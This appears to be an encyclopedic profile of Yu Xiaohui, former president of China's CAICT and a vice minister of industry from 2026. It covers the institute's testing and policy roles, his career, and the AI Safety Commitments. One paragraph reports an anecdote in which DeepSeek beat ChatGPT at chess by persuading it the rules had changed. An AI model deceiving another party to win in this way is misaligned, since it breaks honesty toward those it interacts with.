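# Yu Xiaohui, former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

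## What CAICT is and what its president does

Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖) is a Chinese telecommunications researcher and a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信通院), a state research institute in Beijing. In September 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, appointed him a vice minister of industry and information technology, according to *国务院任免国家工作人员* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua.

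CAICT belongs to the ministry Yu joined, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecommunications and much of Chinese industry. CAICT's researchers write policy papers and draft standards. Its laboratories test phones, network equipment and AI models for the companies that make them, and its managers help run alliances where these companies meet. The president is responsible for all of this work, which many countries divide among separate organisations.

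### History and place under the ministry

CAICT dates its founding to 1957. According to its membership entry at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry group, it began as the academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, became the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998, and took the name of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) in 2008. Its name changed whenever the government reorganised its parent ministry. In English it was called the China Academy of Telecommunication Research, or CATR. The present name was in use by March 2016, and DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, noted that people in the industry still sometimes said CATR.

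The Beijing government's *Academy of Telecommunications Technology*, a page about the academy of the equipment maker Datang, gives that academy the same founding year as CAICT, 1957, and a very similar earlier name, the Research Institute of Posts and Telecommunications. Both organisations therefore claim what looks like the same ancestor. It is probably safer to treat 1957 as the year the old posts ministry set up its research arm than as the year CAICT was founded in anything like its current form.

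A recruitment notice on Zhaopin, a Chinese jobs site, describes CAICT as a research *shiye danwei* directly under MIIT. The term, usually translated as "public institution", means a state body that provides services and is neither a government department nor a company. The rank of a sister body, the China Academy of Industrial Internet, gives an idea of where such institutes stand in the hierarchy. According to its budget statement (中国工业互联网研究院, 2026), the central office that controls state staffing approved its creation in 2018 with the rank of a full bureau, roughly level with a department inside the ministry. Public institutions can also own companies, and CAICT has one in Baoding, near Beijing, that turns its research into products and services and builds test centres for 5G, connected vehicles and industrial networks.

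### What the institute does, and for whom

Much of the policy research begins with a request from government. Xin Yongfei, a vice director of CAICT's policy and economics department, completed many projects for MIIT and for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, according to his biography from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency (*Xin Yongfei*). Provinces and cities are customers too. CAICT's catalogue of services (2021) offered local governments a platform for monitoring their 5G industries, with indices of their performance. In Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west, the provincial institute for industry has joint work with CAICT among its official duties, according to the budget of 贵州省工业和信息化发展研究院.

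The public sees this research through regular reports. CAICT's *Collection of 2023 white papers* covers 5G, broadband, global digital governance, Web3 and low-carbon industry, among other subjects. The institute also issues the phone shipment figures that Chinese news outlets carry. Shipments in September 2026 were 21.86 million handsets, down 21.7% from a year earlier, according to DoNews' *中国信通院*, a technology site's running index of CAICT news. Officials and companies use such figures for planning.

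Some of CAICT's figures depend on broad definitions. *中国数字经济发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026), its annual report on the digital economy, put that economy at 59.2 trillion yuan in 2024, or 43.8% of GDP. A share that large is possible only under a definition that includes what digital technology adds to farms, factories and shops. CAICT's estimate of the "wireless economy", 7.9 trillion yuan in 2024, is similarly broad, and DoNews attributed 57% of it to wireless technology's effect on other activities. These totals are a better measure of how widely a technology is used than of the size of the industry that makes it. They also suit a ministry that wants its field to look important. DigiChina similarly read the 2018 white papers as partly an effort by MIIT to claim a role while several centres of power in the party-state competed to set technology policy.

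CAICT's reports are not always careful. One describes a game of Chinese chess in which the chatbot DeepSeek beat ChatGPT by persuading it that the rules had changed. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, suggests that CAICT got the game wrong and it was Western chess.

Drafting is closer to government than research is, because officials and engineers have to work from the result. Ministries ask CAICT for help with national plans and laws. Xin took part in policy work on Made in China 2025, the programme for upgrading Chinese manufacturing, and CAICT experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law. Local governments ask for development plans for their AI or blockchain industries, a service listed in the 2021 catalogue. CAICT helps draft technical standards through committees. Its staff sit on working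 groups of TC260, the national committee for information security standards, and in November 2025 it announced on its testing site, *CTTL Terminal Labs*, that it had led the drafting of national standards for the reliability of mobile devices. Manufacturers design to such standards, and laboratories, including CAICT's own, test against them.

Technical trials take place before a new kind of network goes on sale, to show ministries and operators whether the equipment meets the specification. The best documented case is 5G. MIIT, the NDRC and the Ministry of Science and Technology set up the IMT-2020 Promotion Group to develop the technology. MIIT oversaw the trials, equipment makers took part, and CAICT was a key technical certifier, checking the equipment against performance and other standards. The third phase ended in mid-2018, according to DigiChina. CAICT has since also worked on trials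 with single companies. In 2022, it and the satellite firm Galaxy Space tested a link between a satellite and small connected devices on the ground.

Companies come to CAICT as customers for routine testing and certification. Car Connectivity Consortium's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* explains that the institute does this work under the brand China Telecommunication Technology Labs, or CTTL. A manufacturer submits a product, the laboratory measures it against a standard, often a foreign one, and the manufacturer uses the report or certificate to satisfy a regulator, a network operator or a buyer. In 2025 CTTL finished its first tests under the EU's accessibility rules and helped a Chinese maker of wireless modules enter the Pakistani market.

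CAICT does some of its tests for the state. It was among the organisations that the authorities certified to take part in the cybersecurity reviews of network products and services required by the Cybersecurity Law. DigiChina called these "so-called third-party technical organizations", and the "so-called" is fair in CAICT's case because it belongs to a ministry.

CAICT's newest line of testing is AI. In 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register their models for safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The tests were scheduled for June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. Companies can show the certificates to customers, while CAICT and its parent ministry get a broader view of different developers' models than any single developer has.

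### Adviser, tester and convener at once

The arrangement works because the ministry keeps the power to decide and CAICT supplies the people who understand the subject. In practice, one person can do both institute and ministry work on the same subject. ITU's *WANG JIAN*, the biography of a Chinese candidate for an ITU post, lists Wang as currently both deputy director of CAICT's international cooperation department and head of the general office in the secretariat of MIIT's committee on ITU affairs.

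Industry alliances extend this to the private sector. They are membership bodies in which companies and institutes draft standards, run tests and publish guidance. CAICT helps oversee the main ones for MIIT, and its staff also hold office in them. In June 2019 Yu was both a vice president of the institute and secretary-general of the Alliance of Industrial Internet (AII), according to a speaker note on a provincial news site, 中国江苏网's *余晓晖 中国信息通信研究院副院长、工业互联网产业联盟秘书长* (2019). AII works on connecting factories and industrial equipment. Companies in an alliance have reason to value early news of policy, and the ministry can hear objections before it issues a rule. CAICT can also use what it learns from the alliances in its other work. It helped lead AII, and in September 2023 its laboratory won accreditation to test the software platforms that industrial internet companies sell.

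That is also why there is worry about CAICT's independence. New America's *Profile* (2018), which carried the DigiChina text, describes the institute in its subtitle as "more than a brain trust, with significant regulatory roles". An organisation that advises the regulator has influence over the companies it tests, even if it never uses that influence. A company might choose CAICT's laboratory, or join its alliance, partly to stay on good terms with MIIT. A company that helps CAICT write a test may also find the test easier to pass. In March 2025 the institute announced on its *CTTL Terminal Labs* that it and Huawei had jointly launched standards and an evaluation scheme for the sound and picture quality of conference systems, which Huawei sells.

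CAICT's roles may conflict most sharply in AI ethics reviews. A draft rule from MIIT and other agencies, translated by Georgetown University's CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, would require organisations that develop AI to set up an ethics review committee or hire an outside one. The government released a final trial version in April 2026. That August, MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported that CAICT was preparing a centre that would both conduct such reviews and advise companies. MIIT would then have helped write the requirement, and its institute would offer a way to meet it. Unless the centre keeps its two services separate, it could end up reviewing arrangements it had recommended.

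China's National Audit Office (审计署) has found violations at institutions of this general type. In *中央部门单位2022年度预算执行等情况审计结果*, its report on central departments' 2022 budgets, the office found that 29 bodies under ministries had improperly earned 558 million yuan, including by lending their qualification certificates to other firms. Three departments and seven such bodies had collected a further 32 million yuan through improper award schemes and forums, or by trading on a department's influence. In its report on the 2024 budgets, *中央部门单位2024年度预算执行等情况审计结果*, the office traced 88% of the problem money it found to subordinate bodies and concluded that the drift of violations from ministries down to those bodies had not fundamentally changed. These findings show that the temptation is real and that the Chinese state knows about it, but they are not evidence of wrongdoing at CAICT.

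CAICT presents serving both government and industry as its purpose. In a self-description posted by GSA, an association of mobile equipment suppliers, it calls itself a think tank for the government and "an innovation and development platform for the industry". The sister academy's official mission likewise includes both supporting government supervision and helping companies. These statements explain the double role, but outside checks on the laboratories better address the concern about it. OpenGov Asia reported that the 2023 accreditation was granted by CNAS, the national accreditation service, and under CMA, the state approval scheme for testing bodies. The French operator Orange and the American wireless association CTIA have authorised CAICT laboratories for particular tests, and in 2022 the ITU recognised one as competent to test against ITU standards.

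These checks show whether a laboratory measures correctly. They matter most for a phone antenna or a battery, where someone else wrote the standard and a foreign buyer would notice a bad result. They offer much less assurance about an AI safety assessment, where CAICT chooses the tests, runs them and issues the certificate.

### The president's job

MIIT supervises CAICT directly, so the ministry and its party leadership most likely choose the president, as is usual for Chinese public institutions. Chinese state institutes have a Communist Party committee alongside their management. The committee's secretary normally leads on senior personnel and major decisions, and the president on research and daily business. *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026), published by the national radio broadcaster CNR, includes the short official CV that accompanied Yu's promotion and lists him as CAICT's former president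 and deputy party secretary. The deputy title implies that he headed the management while someone else headed the committee, though at some institutes one person is both president and party secretary.

Much of the president's work is public. CAICT's leaders often speak at industry conferences and write articles that put forward MIIT's view of a technology, so what the president says is usually close to the ministry's position. Vice presidents share this work. One of them, Wang Zhiqin, presented the institute's ten industry trends for 2025 at its annual report meeting.

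The president also chairs outside bodies, though not always the same ones. Cao Shumin was president in March 2016, when the Boao Forum's guest page, *CAO Shumin* (2016), listed her as chair of both the IMT-2020 Promotion Group and AII. She was also deputy chief engineer of a national research programme on mobile broadband. Liu Duo, a vice president of CATR from 2011 to 2015, became president in 2016, according to ITU's *Liu Duo*. If the Boao page was up to date, the handover came after the middle of March. Like Cao, Liu chaired AII, which suggests that the chair went with the presidency more than with the person. Liu was also vice chair of the China Communications Standards Association and a vice president of the Internet Society of China. Yu, who was still a vice president in the summer of 2019, succeeded her.

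## Yu's posts, from researcher to vice minister

Yu's official CV, which CNR carried on 20 September 2026, is three sentences long and has no dates, so most of the chronology has to come from elsewhere, chiefly biographies and news reports that give his job title on a particular day. The earliest is ITU's *YU Xiaohui*, a short biography filed under a June 2014 event. A speaker note on 中国江苏网 dates from June 2019. *中国信通院余晓晖* (2021), from the news site Huanqiu, covers a conference in May 2021, and *余晓晖出任工信部副部长* (2026), from the telecoms news site C114, covers meetings at the ministry in September 2026.

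Few of the dates below are exact, because a source that gives Yu's title on a certain day shows only that he held the post by then, not when he got it.

| Post | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications researcher | From about 1991 | ITU |
| Chief engineer, CATR | In post in June 2014 | ITU |
| Vice president, CAICT | In post on 11 June 2019 | 中国江苏网 |
| President, CAICT | In post on 26 May 2021; had left by 20 September 2026 | Huanqiu; CNR |
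| Deputy party secretary, CAICT | Start unknown; had left by 20 September 2026 | CNR |
| Member of the 14th National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body | Member on 20 September 2026 | CNR |
| Vice minister, MIIT | Among the ministry's leaders on 18 September 2026; appointment published on 20 September | C114; Xinhua |

All of these sources link the name Yu Xiaohui to CATR, CAICT or the ministry, so they probably refer to the same person. The risk of confusing two people with that name is greater with prize lists and academic papers, which often give a name alone.

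### Network research in the 1990s

In 2014, ITU said Yu had been a professional researcher for over 23 years, which puts his start at about 1991. He would have started earlier if ITU reused an older text, and the 23 years may include time as a postgraduate.

His first speciality was the design of communication networks. 中国江苏网 lists his subjects in the 1990s as network simulation, routing, traffic control, and optimisation and planning. Simulation means building a software model of a network and sending imaginary traffic through it, so that engineers can find congested points before anyone buys equipment. Routing research deals with the path each call or data packet takes. Traffic control keeps a route working when too many people want to use it at once. Planners use the results to decide how much capacity to build and where.

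According to the same note, Yu led the drafting of overall technical plans that were used nationwide, with good economic and social results. The note does not identify the plans or the networks they were for, and such praise is standard in Chinese official biographies. But a nationwide rollout would have needed the backing of the posts ministry, which ran China's telephone network for most of the decade. So Yu was probably already at the ministry's research academy, CAICT's forerunner, although neither biography names his employer in those years.

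His education is a larger gap. Neither biography mentions a university or a degree, nor does the 2026 CV. ITU has included education in at least one other biography, that of Liu Duo, Yu's predecessor as president, which opens with her degrees from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The CV does give Yu's professional grade, which indicates his standing but not what he studied. He is a *zheng gaoji gongchengshi* (正高级工程师), the highest grade of engineer in China, roughly level with a full professor. It corresponds to the "professorate senior engineer" in Liu's biography.

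### From engineering to policy

From about 2000, Yu's work widened from networks to the industry and policy around them. According to 中国江苏网, he ran studies of broadband, the mobile internet, cloud computing and the internet of things (objects and machines that send data over a network), and took part in research and drafting for national strategies, policies and plans. Its note doesn't identify these documents or show how much he contributed to them.

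By June 2014 he was chief engineer of CATR, as CAICT was then called in English. The chief engineer (总工程师) of a Chinese institute is its senior technical officer, responsible for the quality of technical work across departments and usually part of the leadership, with the president and vice presidents. ITU does not give the year he took the post. It lists his recent interests as broadband planning, the mobile internet, the internet of things and smart cities, which use digital systems to manage services such as transport and energy.

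Yu also led the Chinese technical expert group in the EU-China Smart Green City Cooperation, the only international post listed in any of the biographies. The title suggests technical exchange with European specialists more than negotiation, but ITU doesn't give dates for the role or describe what the group produced.

His awards are even harder to assess. ITU says he has won more than ten, all for research on information and communications technology, but does not name the awards or the bodies that gave them. Chinese research prizes range from national science awards to those given by trade associations and individual institutes, so the number alone means little. The 2019 note is longer and in most respects more flattering, but it does not mention awards.

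The two biographies also list different fields. The 2019 list drops smart cities and begins with the industrial internet, which was not on the 2014 list. The State Council made the industrial internet a national priority in 2017. CAICT's research tends to follow such priorities, and Yu's own work seems to have done the same. Neither biography names AI, though the "next generation of information technology" in the 2019 note could include it.

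### Vice president and government adviser

Yu became a vice president of CAICT before 11 June 2019, and probably after June 2014, since ITU would have had reason to include the higher title if he had already held it.

By 2019, in addition to his post in the industrial internet alliance, he sat on five expert committees that advised the government. He was secretary-general of the committee for Internet Plus, a national programme to spread internet technology to other industries, and deputy secretary-general of the strategic advisory committee on the industrial internet. He was an ordinary member of MIIT's committee on intelligent manufacturing and of two national committees, one on the internet of things and one on "strategic emerging industries", the sectors the state most wants to develop.

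The two secretarial posts probably mattered most. Ordinary members attend meetings and comment on papers, while a secretary-general usually organises the meetings, arranges the research and oversees the drafting of the committee's advice, so he has more influence over what reaches the government. Because its vice president held such a post, CAICT's own researchers could supply much of the material. The note does not record when Yu joined any of these committees or whether he stayed on them as president.

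SCO (2020) describes a December 2020 visit to CAICT that included a meeting between Vladimir Norov, secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and Wang Zhiqin, a CAICT vice president. The organisation is a political and security grouping that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states. The account does not mention Yu or name the institute's president at the time. CAICT had more than one vice president, so Wang's presence does not show whether Yu still had the same title.

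### President of CAICT

Yu was president by 26 May 2021, when Huanqiu gave him that title in its report on a discussion of the industrial internet at the China International Big Data Industry Expo. He therefore took over between the June 2019 speaker note and that date. ITU dates Liu Duo's appointment to 2016 but does not say when she left. The simplest reading is that Yu succeeded her directly, since no other president's name appears between theirs.

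Yu led CAICT for at least five years and three months if he stayed until he joined the ministry. That is probably longer than Liu's term, which lasted a little over five years at most if she took office after mid-March 2016. Yu was also deputy secretary of the institute's Communist Party committee, but the CV does not date that role.

While president he probably joined the CPPCC, whose 14th National Committee began its five-year term in March 2023. Members meet in Beijing each spring and submit proposals to government departments, which must reply but need not agree. Members do not pass laws. Party bodies and the CPPCC's own leadership select them, so a seat suggests that the authorities consider someone a reliable and prominent representative of a field. The CV lists the membership first and, unlike the CAICT posts, does not mark it as former. It does not name the CPPCC professional or political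 group he sits with.

### The move to the ministry

The first public sign of Yu's promotion was his inclusion in a list of ministry leaders at MIIT meetings on 18 September 2026. That morning the ministry held a meeting of its party leadership group, then one for its officials, about the development of advanced manufacturing. Li Lecheng, the minister and party secretary, spoke at both. The website C114 listed Yu sixth among the nine other ministry leaders present and concluded that evening that he had become a vice minister.

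This inference was good but not certain, because "ministry leaders" (部领导) can include people other than vice ministers, such as a ministry's chief engineer and chief economist. Yu could have joined the leadership in one of those posts. Xinhua confirmed the inference at 17:41 on 20 September, when it published the State Council's latest appointments and removals with Yu's name at the top.

The two dates are consistent, because in China the party leadership settles senior appointments before the government announces them, and a new official may start attending meetings in between. The notice has no separate date for the decision, so 20 September is the date of publication. Yu was evidently working in the ministry at least two days earlier.

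It is also unclear from the notice whether Yu replaced anyone. The notice lists eight appointments and four removals, including the appointment of one deputy head and the removal of another at the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The only change it lists at MIIT is Yu's appointment, so he may have filled a post that was already vacant.

The promotion probably raised Yu by one grade. If CAICT has full-bureau rank like its sister academy, its president ranked one grade below a vice minister. The change in authority was larger, because a vice minister helps direct the departments that write and enforce the rules.

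MIIT's vice ministers divide the ministry's departments among themselves, and neither the State Council notice nor the CV shows which ones Yu oversees. The best clue is the speech he gave as vice minister on 23 September, reported by Xinhua, to open that year's international information and communications exhibition in Beijing. He discussed communication networks, satellite internet and computing facilities. Those topics would fit a telecommunications portfolio, as would his whole career. But vice ministers often stand in for one another at public events, and one speech in his first week is weak evidence. He could equally have been given science and technology, or the digital side of manufacturing.

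The succession at CAICT is also unclear. None of the September reports on Yu's promotion names a new or acting president. Liu and Yu were both vice presidents of the institute before they led it, so another internal promotion is plausible, but the ministry could also send one of its own officials.

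## His work in industry alliances and on AI

Before he joined the ministry, Yu was secretary-general of two alliances that CAICT helps to run, AII and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The AIIA post involved him in AI safety, because CAICT used the alliance to get Chinese companies to sign the AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges.

### Posts in AII and AIIA

Yu was probably speaking for the alliance before 11 June 2019, when 中国江苏网 gave his AII title. Slides filed under his name for a late-2018 event of the Industrial Internet Consortium, AII's American-founded counterpart, describe AII's structure and plans but do not give his post (Yu, 2018).

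Yu's two predecessors as president of CAICT had chaired AII, so he would have been the obvious person to chair it next, but whether he did is unconfirmed. Their example doesn't prove that he did, because the president of CAICT served as secretary-general of AIIA rather than chair.

The evidence for that post comes from CAICT itself, which provides AIIA's secretariat. In a statement about an event on 26 July 2025, CAICT called Yu its president and AIIA's secretary-general. ITHome (2025), a technology news site, gave him the same titles four days later, but its article repeats most of CAICT's text, so it is not independent confirmation.

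Neither source dates his appointment. On 3 February 2026, he presented AIIA's priorities for the year at a plenary meeting in Beijing. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards work, lists him only as CAICT's president. Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister of MIIT, chaired the alliance's strategic committee. Yu probably gave up his AIIA post when he joined the ministry, since China restricts officials from holding office in industry bodies, but no announcement of a successor has confirmed this.

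### From a members' draft to a standard, a test or a pledge

AII had 834 members by late 2018, up from 143 at the start of the chart in Yu's slides. MIIT supplied its steering committee. Twelve working groups covered broad subjects such as networks and security, nine task groups covered narrower ones such as blockchain, and other groups covered individual industries. The secretariat used a CAICT email address.

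Members of one of these groups with an interest in the subject normally write the first draft. Other members and outside experts comment, and the alliance publishes the result as a report or technical specification. This document is not binding. It can become an industry or national standard only if a formal standards committee takes it up, and even then many Chinese standards are voluntary. The alliance document is still valuable because it gives the committee a starting text that large companies have already accepted.

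AII began by deciding which standards the field needed. Between February 2016 and February 2018 it set up a technology and standards group and issued two frameworks, one for the industrial internet as a whole and one for its software platforms. The general framework sorted future standards into three groups: basic matters such as terminology and testing, the main technologies, and applications in particular industries. More specific documents followed the same divisions. One, which a laboratory could turn into a checklist, set out how to assess whether a platform's service is trustworthy.

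Members also tested the technology. By late 2018 AII had 45 testbeds, trial installations where companies connect real equipment. In one, CAICT, Huawei, the Shenyang Institute of Automation and a Shanghai innovation centre worked on time-sensitive networking, a form of Ethernet that delivers data within a guaranteed time. This lets factory machines that need signals on time share a network with ordinary computers. Before a requirement is written into a standard, a trial like this can show whether any supplier can meet it.

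AIIA, founded in 2017, is larger. It had 1,439 members and 45 working groups in February 2026, according to SESEC, and had published 58 technical specifications and 13 research reports in the previous year. It also develops tests, including the AI Safety Benchmark, which checks models for harmful content, weak data protection and ethical problems, including when they describe pictures or generate them from text. The alliance presented version 2.0 of the benchmark at the February meeting.

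Pledges follow a similar route but are signed at the end. On 31 May 2019 AIIA released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry and gave its members and the public until 30 June to comment, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that this pledge and other AIIA recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. That may overstate AIIA's part, since the Cyberspace Administration led the drafting and had its own reasons for wanting the rules. Still, companies have some reason to treat an AIIA pledge as an early sign of regulation.

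### The AI Safety Commitments

CAICT drafted the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) through AIIA and published them in December 2024. China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) names 17 initial signatories:

- Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Ant Group and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance
- the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
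- SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm, which are older AI companies
- Huawei and the security company 360
- China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

Each company made six pledges.

| Pledge | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| 1. Organisation | Appoint a head of AI safety and a team to assess risks; set "realistic" risk baselines; take precautions with open-source releases; manage risks from development through to deployment |
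| 2. Model testing | Have specialists attack each model to find its weaknesses ("red-teaming") before a release or update; test large models' reasoning and decisions, and their reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law |
| 3. Data | Find and deal with poisoned training data; encrypt business data and control access to it; prevent models from revealing trade secrets or users' information |
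| 4. Infrastructure | Monitor the hardware and software that run AI systems; carry out regular penetration tests; prepare an emergency response and assign responsibility for it |
| 5. Transparency | Disclose safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where it applies, and its limits and risks |
| 6. Frontier research | Study risks in new applications, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots; publish the findings; develop AI that helps with social problems |

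Yu's best-documented part in this work came at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 26 July 2025 he joined a panel discussion and led the release of an expanded version, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another MIIT research institute. The host was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. CAICT's statement describes Yu's role but does not quote him, and it is unknown how much of either text he wrote.

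The framework kept the first five pledges almost unchanged, rewrote the sixth, and added a seventh on international cooperation and public education in AI. CAICT presented the change to the sixth pledge as an addition on frontier risks. Companies did now promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but the pledge no longer mentioned bias or uncontrollable elements in agents and robots.

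To follow up, CAICT set up a website where signatories could report what they had done. Eighteen companies reported on the six original pledges in July 2025, and 22 had signed by January 2026, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告(2025年)* (2026), its report on AI safety governance. CAICT also promised to use testing to put the framework into practice.

### Criticism of the pledges, and the case for them

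Nobody can enforce the commitments, which include no penalties or deadlines and let each company set its own risk baselines. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats compliance as a key test of whether Chinese developers care about safety. It compares these commitments with the earlier Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, according to the article, and compliance among the other companies was patchy.

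The Chinese pledges are also weaker than the Seoul ones on the most serious risks. Singer found many similarities, including some identical wording, but only the Seoul signatories promised to define thresholds of severe risk and plan how they would respond if a model reached them. The Chinese text has more on data security, infrastructure and open-source models. Singer suggests that the government may have seen such thresholds as too restrictive while it was relying on AI for economic growth. A company could apparently keep all six Chinese pledges and still release a model that its own tests had found dangerous, provided it disclosed the risk.

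AI Frontiers also saw a bad sign in the absence of DeepSeek and others from the July 2025 framework, which it called the second round of commitments. This criticism is less convincing. Research institutions launched the framework, and CAICT said it would carry it out with the companies that had already signed, which included DeepSeek. DeepSeek's absence from the launch is therefore not good evidence that it had withdrawn.

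The organisers justify voluntary pledges partly as a way to build trust. In the preamble, the signatories describe self-discipline as key to earning the confidence of the global community, and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders". CAICT also argues in its 2026 report that AI changes too quickly for fixed standards or later repairs to control it, and that no company can manage the risks alone, because knowledge of weaknesses and defences is scattered among many of them. A pledge can get companies to start sharing that knowledge before regulators know exactly what to require.

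Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, similarly argues that voluntary commitments cannot replace regulation but can set a minimum standard, and that MIIT's backing gives them more weight in China than industry promises usually have. Chinese developers also face binding rules on registering algorithms and assessing security.

MIIT's support probably explains why so many companies signed and reported, but it gives them much less reason to publish bad results. The companies write their own disclosures. CAICT's report presents these disclosures as progress and thanks four of the signatories (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile) for their help. Independent tests would be better evidence, but CAICT concedes in the report that the industry has no agreed safety benchmark and that results from different institutions are hard to compare.

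### Yu's statements on AI

Yu's 2018 slides for AII already included a fairly cautious section on AI in industry. According to the slides, existing AI frameworks responded too slowly for real-time control, their designers had not made reliability a priority, and the results of algorithms based on probability could not be clearly explained. These objections concern engineering more than AI's effect on society, but they matter in a factory, where a late or unexplained decision can stop a production line or injure someone.

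By 2026 he was much more optimistic. At the AIIA meeting in February he expected China's core AI industry to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan and picked out large models, demand for computing power, agents and robots as the main trends of the previous year. SESEC reports five priorities that he set for the alliance:

- a national platform for testing and validation
- a collection of high-value uses of AI
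- closer links between chip and model developers, and between industry and finance
- support for Chinese companies abroad and for international partnerships
- stronger self-discipline by the industry, to improve security and governance

Most of these were about growth, though the last continued the work on the commitments.

Yu made his clearest public remarks on safety at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan, on 25 March 2026. He said many people were keen to try an open-source agent nicknamed "lobster" even if they did not understand it well, and he regarded this enthusiasm as one of China's strengths. He also said that AI companies in China and abroad had a major responsibility to make their models and agents more secure. He added that his team had persuaded more than ten leading Chinese companies to make safety commitments and disclose information about them.

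These remarks come from GMT8 Press' *Yu Xiaohui, Dean of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology* (2026), a rough English version on a news aggregator, so the exact wording is unreliable. It also quotes him as citing tests that put mainstream language models at "about 15% to 30%", without saying what the tests measured. They may have measured hallucination, or how often models state false things. CAICT's own tests, reported in January, found hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or sound. But the figure could equally be the success rate of attacks, which would fit better with a speech about security.

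On 24 July, while still CAICT's president, he spoke at an MIIT event in Chengdu for members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of Pacific Rim economies. He was there to release a collection of examples of digital technology and AI from the region, according to National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper. One was an Indonesian cloud service that combines different kinds of chips and lets small companies pay for computing power as they use it. Another was a Siemens factory in Chengdu that saves more than 850,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year with an AI system for managing energy and carbon emissions. Yu concluded that countries in the region were moving from isolated uses of technology to using it across whole supply chains, though examples chosen for a diplomatic event are weak evidence of a regional trend. He also said he wanted digital technology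 to become a global public good.

Yu made the statements above for CAICT or one of its alliances, but in his exhibition speech for the ministry on 23 September, he was setting out policy for the operators and manufacturers it regulates. He called for closer integration of AI with communications and said the industry should study in advance how AI might transform its networks, according to Xinhua. He also asked for better coordination between networks and computing centres, so that users can reach spare capacity elsewhere.

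In October he called manufacturing the main battleground for putting AI to use. CNR reported on 16 October that he had told the industry to concentrate on raw materials, equipment, consumer goods and electronics, and to develop specialised agents for them. He promised both a new national guide to AI standards and connections between computing centres, and said the national AI fund should attract more private investment. MIIT put the fund at 60 billion yuan.

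None of the reports of his ministry speeches mentions the safety commitments. Little can be inferred from this, because the reports are short, the events were about networks and factories, and his APEC speech, given while he was still at CAICT, was just as promotional.

### The list of October 2026

Yu's October remarks accompanied a list of "high-value scenarios" for AI in industry, which MIIT released on 15 October. A scenario is a specific task in a particular industry, such as inspecting a product or planning maintenance. Research institutes and companies compiled more than 1,000 from actual production in 20 sectors, including petrochemicals, steel, cars and consumer electronics. The list was meant to reduce waste. Experts quoted by CNR said some companies duplicated projects, adopted AI because others had, and struggled to repeat one factory's success in another.

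Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, explained the method. A scenario has to meet a real business need, bring benefits that other companies can reproduce on a large scale, and be within reach of current technology. CAICT and its partners then grade it by maturity:

- **Rollout** (推广级): the application runs stably and other companies can copy it.
- **Validation** (验证级): a pilot is complete, but the application still needs wider use.
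- **Breakthrough** (攻关级): developers are still working on the technical problems.

Suppose a steelmaker wants to use cameras and an AI model to find surface defects. If the list grades this use as "rollout", the company can look for a proven supplier and ask mainly about price and installation. A "validation" grade would suggest a trial on one production line first, since the system might have worked only with one plant's lighting and types of steel. With a "breakthrough" grade, the company would be paying for research and might do better to wait or share the cost with a university.

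The lowest grade is hard to reconcile with Wei's own conditions, because an application that still needs a technical breakthrough may not be within reach of current technology. The ministry may have included such cases to direct research money as well as purchases. Including them makes the total of 1,000 less informative than it looks, and CNR's report does not give the number of listed scenarios in each grade. Wei said that nearly half of all AI applications of this kind were stuck at the pilot stage.

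Yu and Wei divided the presentation as ministry and institute usually do. Yu named the industries that should act and the support they could expect, while Wei explained how to judge an application. Yu had already worked on the same idea from the institute's side. In February he included a collection of high-value scenarios among the priorities he gave AIIA, and eight months later the ministry published one with him as vice minister. CNR does not name the organisations that compiled the list, so AIIA's part is unconfirmed, but the project very probably began while Yu was still running CAICT.
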